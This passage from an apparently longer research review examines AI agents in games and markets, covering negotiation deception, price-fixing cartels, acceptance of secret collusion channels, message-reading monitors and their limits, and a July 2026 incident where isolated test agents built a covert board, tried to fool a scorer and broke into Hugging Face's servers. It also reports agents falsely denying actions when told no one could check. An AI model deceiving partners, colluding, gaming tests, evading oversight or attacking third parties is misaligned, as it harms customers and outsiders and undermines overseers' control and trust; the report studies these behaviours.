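Lying worked well here, as it did for the lone deceiver in the cleaning game, but not in two-player games. One likely reason is that the conversations were private, so a player could tell each opponent a different story. A victim also had two other opponents to worry about, and punishing the liar might have helped one of them win.

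The player with a single partner was more honest and more reliable towards that partner. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings increase reliability. But the player was instructed to return to the same partner every turn, whatever happened, and this may have encouraged loyalty directly. It also won less often, though this could be due to chance.

Agents that kept more of their promises were not always more truthful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent, deceived its partner in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group of models playing from the same 82 starting positions. Yet it kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with 70.2% for the mixed group. An agent can honour a deal for several turns while hiding a plan to break it later, so a good record may be a poor guide to what it will do when the game is nearly won. People who played from these positions kept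 65.4% of their agreements, not significantly different from the mixed group.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this behaviour. They told agents that only one player could win and that deals could change over time, and they called the negotiation tool "collude".

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Server | Nuclear crises | Conquest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Which language the program would use | Territory, and in some scenarios survival | Being the only winner |
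| Repeated contact | Four hours of continuous work | Up to 40 turns, with an earlier deadline in 12 of 21 games | Turns until someone won |
| Outcome all could accept | Asking the users to choose | None under the scoring rules | None at the end, though allies could both gain for a time |
| Chance to discuss terms | Free text at any time | Announcements and threats that arrived a turn late | Private conversations |

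Agents made lasting peace only in the experiment that offered an outcome they could all accept, as bargaining theory predicts. In the conquest game, two players could both gain from a truce until one was close to victory, and their truces lasted roughly that long.

Repeated contact did not keep agents honest, because the others have no time to punish a betrayal that wins the conquest game or comes on the last turn before a deadline. The commitment problem is worst at these moments, when the other side most needs a promise of restraint and the agent that made it gains most by breaking it.

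The experiments also used different models, so the structure of the games may not explain all of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4, which escalated readily in Payne's simulation, is older than all the models Anthropic named in its server experiment, and the oldest of those also did badly at making peace. Mythos 5 might be more restrained in a nuclear crisis, or it might fight harder over a server if it had no user to ask and was instructed to treat any other language as a failure.

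There is some evidence that the newer agents' behavior depended on their aims as well as their situation. A lockout on the server was a winning move, much like the final betrayal in the conquest game. Yet some of the Mythos agents undid lockouts, which an agent that wanted only to install its own version would have had no reason to do.

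## When communicating agents collude in markets and games

When the agents in the server experiment made peace, some of their users lost out, but the agents hadn't set out to profit from that loss. Sellers that stop competing with each other profit at their customers' expense, because the customers pay higher prices. Agents can also collude against a company that runs them all, as OpenAI's agents did during tests in July 2026. Several experiments have examined when ordinary talk between agents turns into collusion.

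### What a private channel adds to a market

In Anthropic's pricing game, described earlier, sellers agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel and matched one another's prices through a public listings board when they didn't. The sellers who could talk privately began colluding in the first round, when one warned the others that a price war would hurt everyone and offered to discuss how to divide the market.

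The channel let sellers propose a minimum price before anyone had tried it and discuss dividing up the market, which is hard to arrange just by watching prices. Sellers could charge the same price as one another without the channel.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, however. Sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price if they competed as hard as possible, because they would undercut one another until the price reached cost. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the matched price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't say what minimum prices the talking sellers agreed on or whether they kept to them. The game therefore shows that agents readily agree on prices when they can talk, but not how much more their customers paid.

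There is better evidence from 2024 that language models can keep prices high without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer) tested this by having agents compete on price. The agents kept prices 30% to 40% above the competitive level, according to the summary in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), and subtle changes to the prompt altered their strategies. Economists had already found similar results with simpler pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error.

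Agrawal and colleagues measured how prices change when sellers can talk. In their market, five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In every round, each agent could name a price for one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint between their prices.

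The sellers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their instructions were to maximise profit, with no suggestion that they collude. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others, and in another ten, sellers couldn't communicate. Other sessions allowed messages and added an overseer, pressure from a chief executive, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval | Total seller profit |
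|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 | $450 |

The average trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap, so this rise is uncertain. The sellers' behaviour changed more clearly. With messages, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. A language model that graded the sellers' private reasoning, without seeing their messages, also found more attempts to coordinate when the sellers could talk.

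Yet sellers that could talk made less money in total, because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that they sold about 43 lots, compared with 79 for the silent sellers. By the same method, the buyers' total gain fell from roughly $980 to $410. The sellers' loss may be due to chance, because the silent sellers' profits varied widely between sessions. But the pattern is plausible, because the buyers were also language models and could refuse to pay.

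### Collusive words and collusive results

Agents may talk about colluding without profiting from it, so a test for collusion has to measure both what they say and whether they profit. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures both in teams of agents that are supposed to work towards a common objective, such as assigning software tasks, moving patients through hospitals or scheduling meetings.

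Each agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on everyone's choices, and the team's objective is to maximise the sum of these rewards. A subgroup counts as colluding if its choices reduce that sum by at least some amount Δ compared with what the team achieves in normal operation. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the agents intended.

To see who benefits, the researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the subgroup. For example, if two agents who share a private channel each have a regret of 1 point and the other four average 3 points, the pair's advantage is 2. A separate language model reads the conversations and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

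Together, the two measures distinguish three kinds of collusion. Collusion is direct when both measures are high, and hidden when there is an advantage without collusive words. Nakamura and colleagues call collusive words without an advantage "collusion on paper".

In one experiment, researchers gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel, without hinting at what it was for, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They ran this ten times with each of 19 models. The private channel raised the collusion score of the conversations by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is about what chance would produce.

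Even the increase in collusive talk may partly reflect harmless coordination. In the paper's example of a private message from an agent not told to collude, the agent claims a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicated work, which is what the team needs. The pair also had more chances to talk than other agents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

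Some models may still collude in practice. Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini another 40 times and found that the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But they chose this model because its first results were high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

Collusion was much more common when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. With this instruction, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the conversation score rose by at least one point, also in 15.

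Even then, agents gained little from a private agreement unless they controlled something important. In the hospital task, the researchers told some subgroups to benefit themselves without visibly harming the team. Subgroups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies had an average regret of at most 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with between 0.2 and 0.32 for subgroups made up only of departments within one hospital.

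### Whether agents accept a secret channel

In these experiments, the researchers decided which agents got a communication channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents a channel and let them refuse it. They used two four-player games. One was a version of the cleaning game described earlier, in which players gather apples and clean up pollution. The other was Liar's Bar, in which players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge risks elimination.

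Agents were offered either a private message channel or private strategic advice, and were told that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to pick a partner, who could also refuse. Ten of the 12 models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

Their refusals depended on the offer's wording. When it described the channel as private but not as unfair, Claude accepted every time and Qwen accepted 58% of the time. When it raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time, although three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

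Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models. The table shows how often each accepted the message channel, based on 50 offers per cell.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Neutral, told an evaluator can inspect the decision | Neutral, told an evaluator cannot inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
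| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz treat every acceptance as a failure, which seems too strict for the neutral offers, because an agent could reasonably assume that a private channel from the game's designer is part of the game. The designer's approval appears to matter to some models even when the offer mentions unfairness. When the researchers removed any reference to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to zero. But most of the models that had accepted the original offer also accepted the revised one. Accepting an openly unfair tool is better evidence of willingness to collude, and Opus 5 always accepted the channel on those terms.

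In a test of how agents used the tools, four small open models played full games. In Liar's Bar, players in a secret pair challenged 97.6% of the time without the private channel and 30.7% with it, while their points per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. About three-quarters of their private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other, and about four-fifths revealed the sender's cards.

Final scores were more unequal with the channel than with the private advice, even though the advice told partners not to challenge each other. This suggests that exchanging information helped the pairs more than a ready-made plan did, though the researchers ran each version with only three random seeds.

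These pairs profited from their channel, while those in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't. One likely reason is that players in Liar's Bar compete for points, so each pair could gain at the others' expense, whereas the agents in the earlier experiment all had the same objective. The offer in Liar's Bar also made clear that the tool gave an unfair advantage, which suggested how to use it.

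### Copies of the same model

Copies of one model may collude more easily because they tend to reason alike. Anthropic suggests that this similarity can eliminate competition without any agreement. If each seller reasons that undercutting would start a price war, they may all keep their prices high.

Agrawal and colleagues varied which models acted as the five sellers. The average trade price was $91.44 when all five were GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all five were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three were GPT-4.1 and two were Claude. If each seller in the mixed group had traded at its model's average price from the single-model groups, the mixed group would have averaged $90.32. The actual price was slightly lower, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The mixed group made the highest total profit, so mixing models didn't clearly weaken the sellers' position.

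Mixing helped more in the secret-tools study, because some models refused to take part. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret channel, but only 30% of those acceptances led to a working alliance, because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. For the same reason, only 23% of DeepSeek-R1's acceptances led to an alliance. A group of different models that were all willing to collude wouldn't have this protection.

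### Repeated play and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

According to the cartel theory described earlier, sellers can sustain a price agreement only if they expect to meet again often enough. Agents meet many times in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which each model runs a competing vending machine for a simulated year. The agents can email one another, and each aims to finish with as much money as possible.

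In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took part in a simulated vending competition. They wrote to one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

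If customers always buy the cheapest drink, a seller that keeps to such an agreement earns 65 cents on a third of all sales, while one that undercuts the agreed price by a penny earns 64 cents on nearly all of them. Sol therefore gained from having the others believe its proposal, whether or not it planned to comply, just as a player in Aumann's game gains from having the other player believe the message "I will hunt stag."

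Opus 5 proposed or joined several price agreements and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it noted that fixing prices could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

A year of repeated dealings was not enough to keep these agents loyal, which gives some support to the view that cartels are fragile. But customers don't necessarily benefit when a cartel member undercuts the agreed price by a penny, since $2.14 is still 43% above cost. Their gain depends on how far prices fall afterwards. The reports compare different models rather than shorter and longer competitions, so it's unclear from them how much repetition contributed to the agreements or the betrayals.

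### Training and instructions to make money

Models have formed cartels in this test since at least Claude Opus 4.6, which fixed the price of bottled water with a rival, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs also found deception and power-seeking in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic blamed some of this on the business training and the training against hostile agents mentioned earlier, and left both out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, whereas Anderson says the behaviour disappeared. The change seems to have reduced lying more than collusion. It may also be why Opus 4.8 made less money. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a study guide to the release, adds that the model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating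 with other agents.

Collusion increased again in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, this gap could be due to chance. If it is real, either later training had a similar effect to the training Anthropic removed, or a capable model with a strong goal of making money doesn't need special training to try forming a cartel.

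Winning doesn't seem to require collusion. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena using "clean tactics", according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but the result suggests that a company can ask its AI agents for high profits without them forming a cartel.

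Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effect of the goal by removing the instruction to maximise points and survival. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the secret channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the advice and 68% for the channel. The eight open-weight models didn't change, and seven of them still accepted both every time. Telling an agent to win can therefore make it more willing to collude, but many models are willing without being told. The models still knew the scoring rules, however, which may have been enough to make them pursue points.

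Pressure from management had the largest effect on prices in the metal auction. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive warning sellers that the company would decommission them if they didn't keep healthy profit margins. The average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26, and the sellers' reasoning showed strong signs of coordination from the start.

But the message also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades. A seller judged on that figure has a reason to refuse low bids even without coordinating with others. Total profit fell to $378, which also suggests that sellers were protecting their average price even when it meant fewer sales. The pressure may therefore have led sellers to hold out for higher prices individually as much as it strengthened the cartel.

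### What oversight changes

The overseer in the auction was a language model that read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. Sellers knew about the monitoring, and the prompt warned that they could lose their trading licences. If the messages in any round received the highest score, all the sellers were limited to five characters per message from then on.

Oversight reduced the average trade price from $90.52 to $86.24, slightly below the price in the sessions without messages. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the new limit, but their prices became less alike. The experiment doesn't show whether the warning, the monitoring or the loss of the channel caused most of the price drop, because the researchers introduced all three together.

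When sellers also faced pressure from the chief executive, the overseer had almost no effect, and the average price was $96.16. This fits the idea that pressure made each seller hold out for a high price on its own. An overseer that only reads messages can stop sellers from discussing a high price, but not from separately insisting on one.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a different kind of monitor. They told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to maximise their joint reward and had another copy of the model read their private channel. Whenever the monitor saw the pair dividing up tasks, it reported this on the team's public board. Over 40 paired runs, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. However, they instructed the monitor to report any private agreement about tasks, including harmless ones. That might be acceptable in a small team, but a company whose agents constantly divide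 up work would get many reports.

Asking agents what they did is much less reliable than checking the record. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models about cases in which they had accepted a secret tool under neutral wording. The models falsely denied accepting it 72 of the 456 times they were asked, almost always when they had been told that the questioner couldn't check the record. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its denials don't show that it was hiding collusion in particular.

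### The conditions compared

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment varied the condition for AI agents and kept the rest of the setting largely the same. "Suggestive" means that the evidence points in one direction but has other plausible explanations. "Unknown" means that no experiment described here isolated the condition.

| Condition | Status | Effect on collusion | Comparison still needed |
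|---|---|---|---|
| Private channel | Tested | More collusive talk, but gains for the colluders only in some settings | A private channel against an equally large public one |
| Shared model | Suggestive | Similar agents may match prices without agreeing, and a model that refuses can block an alliance | Copies against different models that are equally willing to collude |
| Repeated play | Unknown | Theory predicts more stable cartels, but agents in the Arena often broke their agreements | The same market with one round and with many |
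| Profit instruction | Tested | Makes some models more willing to collude, while others are willing without it | The same market with and without a profit goal |
| Oversight | Tested | Reduces collusion when a monitor reads the messages, but may fail when agents are under pressure to keep prices high | Warnings, monitoring and penalties tested separately |

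## How 1,200 isolated agents organised themselves in July 2026

In most of the market experiments, researchers decided whether agents could talk privately. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart built their own communication channel. They were trying to cheat on a test, and their efforts grew into an attack on another company.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the events. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what happened from the records of about 1,300 agents and the messages they exchanged. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

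### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

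Many agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use could not lead to the flag. They looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

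The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of their joint work therefore aimed to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they passed their mistaken belief on to newcomers on the board.

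Some agents tried to get information about the scorer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one of them posted working login details for the site, and the next morning it found a way to extract private data. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in total. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

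The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them may have taken part only briefly, and the group excludes any agent that read the board and quickly left. Activity fell early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

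### How the agents organised

Requests for help brought the agents together. Wijk and colleagues counted about 19,000 questions and requests on the board, and about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas. Many posts were too terse for an outsider to follow easily, but other agents often understood them at once. The investigators suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

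About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with a much larger computing budget and the same task as the agent that had started the board. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer decided that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to the newcomer.

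The agents also developed rules for things they shared. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to pause or block an action, and named an owner for some files. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not reply. Another member had a copy, but only the owner was allowed to change the file, and the member wondered whether breaking that rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

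In Anthropic's server experiment, agents suspected sabotage and retaliated after a similar surprise. The July 2026 agents had a rule about who could act and a way to ask, but they also shared a goal, so the missing file gave them less reason to be suspicious.

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result "saves hundreds". The first agent was reluctant but reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". Its promise was not binding but seems to have influenced its decision. The investigators were not certain that it ran the experiment.

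Agents also treated what others were doing as a reason to join in. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on the company's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI reports that the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, even though the message didn't come from a person in charge.

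The board seems to have replaced human authority for some agents. Between three and six agents considered alerting people to what was happening, but none did. Some instead asked the board for permission. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first complied. The group could therefore restrain its members as well as encourage them, although Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

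### Disputes and refusals

Some disputes still arose despite good communication. One agent complained that another's constant activity was blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Another found that someone had changed a shared code repository despite its HOLD. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent, decided to reverse the change and planned to post a veto. A third agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead.

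Most of these disputes look like miscoordination, because the agents largely shared a goal. False identities made the disputes worse. On 13 July, one agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action the other agent had not wanted. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that the same agent had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

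A few agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, though it gives no count. This qualifies Anderson's statement, mentioned earlier, that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the others. Some of the clearest hostility between these agents therefore protected people outside the group. Those interventions would count as failures if conflict were measured only by attacks between agents.

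Whether recruitment was hostile is harder to judge. An agent with no chance of passing loses little if it is persuaded to run one last experiment. But recruiters also persuaded an agent with a very large budget left, after it had considered whether agreeing would mean giving up its own chance of passing. The recruiters were wrong about how the scorer worked, so that agent may have given up a task it could have passed. They apparently believed their own argument, so this looks more like a shared mistake than deliberate exploitation.

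### Why they helped one another

The agents had a common interest in finding a trick that would work on every task. OpenAI scored them separately, so one agent's success took nothing from another. They therefore lacked the main reason for conflict in the server experiment, where only one version of the program could run.

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table leaves out a less common one about restarting the test programs.

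| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details that could be shared | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with their own task.

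Common interest explains the sacrifices less well. Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run, and with it a remaining 5% chance of passing, but would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The others could expect 0.3 more passes in total and the volunteer 0.05 fewer, so the group would benefit but the volunteer would gain nothing. A purely self-interested agent would refuse and wait for another to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues did not notice this kind of free-riding, and found that explicit trades of favours were very rare.

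This suggests that the agents had some general inclination to help their peers. Several wrote that their work would benefit the others and not themselves. But many volunteers thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so even a slight preference for helping could have been enough to make them volunteer. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own shortly before submitting its answer. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and thought the others would learn too little to justify that.

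Training may have produced this inclination. When OpenAI trains agents to divide up a task, it gives them an official communication tool. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised a channel and training then reinforced the habit. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply.

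These findings are stronger evidence that training encouraged agents to communicate than that it made them obey each other. OpenAI believes training did both, but has not compared the research model with a similar one that lacked this training. The research model also trained while agents were using earlier message boards, so it may have learned the habit of communicating from those as well as from the official tool.

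Agents from another company have also coordinated without permission. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing several models on a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent publicly offered to work with others and left accounts that later agents found and used. Anderson identifies these agents as instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way to OpenAI, so this case doesn't rule out training as the cause.

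The agents on the board were also not typical of the tens of thousands in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Most agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of whether an agent that was working honestly would have joined the attack.

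Selection can explain why so many agents on the board were willing to break the rules, and their common interest can explain why they had little to fight over. Neither fully explains why agents accepted orders from strangers or gave up their own runs. They plausibly accepted orders because they were trained to work under other agents, and gave up their runs because they had learned a habit of helping, but the evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot rule out that the agents cooperated because nearly all of them were copies of one model.

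### Peace inside the group, harm outside it

The agents colluded against OpenAI and also harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. They showed little hostility to one another for a group of that size, and the skills that kept hostility low also made the attack more effective. Because they could divide up work, share findings and wait for one another, they could break into more systems together than separately.

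But the case doesn't show that communication reduced hostility. Without the board, the agents would have had little contact and so little opportunity to fight, and their disputes followed once it connected them. A fairer test would put agents in contact through a shared resource, let only some groups exchange messages, and, in some groups, make one agent's success harm the others.

The evidence that communication increased the harm is stronger. Hundreds of agents joined after one of them posted a working method, and many used login details they had not found themselves. But OpenAI had no comparable set of agents that stayed isolated, so nobody can say how much damage the agents would have done without communicating. In May, an agent in an unrelated training run had already used someone else's exposed login details to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

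The investigation may make the group look friendlier and better organised than it was. Wijk and colleagues had only six days and a huge amount of text, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied, but could not rule that out.

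The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do and gave some agents far more computing time than customers get. In a later version of the test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems. That experiment didn't measure cooperation, so it doesn't show whether agents would be less willing to follow one another under normal conditions.

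## Whether AIs can make promises binding and claims checkable

During the July 2026 attack, some agents signed their messages so that others could check who had written them. A signature doesn't show that a message is true or that its writer will keep a promise. People who expect advanced AIs to avoid conflict think the AIs will solve both problems by inspecting one another and binding themselves to agreements. People who doubt that plain talk reduces conflict mostly accept that this would help, but doubt that AIs will be able to do it in time. The theory is well developed, but experiments with language models have only begun.

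### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a move. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) quote the program that resolves the dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

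Suppose Row and Column play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. The usual argument for defecting fails here because it takes Column's move as fixed, when that move depends on what Row submits.

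Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to agree on the matching program, which they can do through plain talk. If each player chooses between the matching program and constant defection, each gets 3 when both choose the matching program and 1 otherwise. A player that secretly plans to defect therefore gains nothing by persuading the other to submit the matching program. This makes "Let's both submit this program" as believable as "I will hunt stag" in the plain Stag Hunt.

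*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to work from 1984 and 1988, before Tennenholtz's paper. It is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player added a comment that didn't change how its program runs, the other program would defect. To cooperate, agents from different developers would need source code that matched character for character.

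### Proofs and simulations instead of matching text

A program can instead check what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical text and never cooperate with a program that defects against them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that searches for a formal proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof allow only true conclusions, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

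When two copies of this program meet, each seems to need a proof that the other has already found one. They cooperate anyway if the length limit is high enough, because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

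The same reasoning can produce mutual defection. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it both defect, because this time the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the trusting program meets the cautious one, the trusting program cooperates and the cautious one defects. It is therefore hard to judge how well a program will cooperate by how friendly it seems.

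A simpler method is to run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. A player that always defects against this program gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

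### When the disclosed program isn't the one that runs

Suppose Row can show Column a cooperative program and secretly run a different one. Column's program responds only to the program Row shows, so Row can defect without losing Column's cooperation, and the players are back in the original dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, then, leaving aside randomised choices, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game.

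Testing the other agent helps only if it can't tell a test from a real encounter. Otherwise, it can cooperate in tests and defect when the encounter is real.

Language models make this problem worse because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. An agent could get around this by writing a short, readable program to act in its place. The Rust and TypeScript agents could hand control of the server to a scheduler that runs each version for half the day. Each agent would still need to know that the scheduler controls the server and that its rival hasn't kept a spare password. The company that owns the server could guarantee this far more easily than either agent could.

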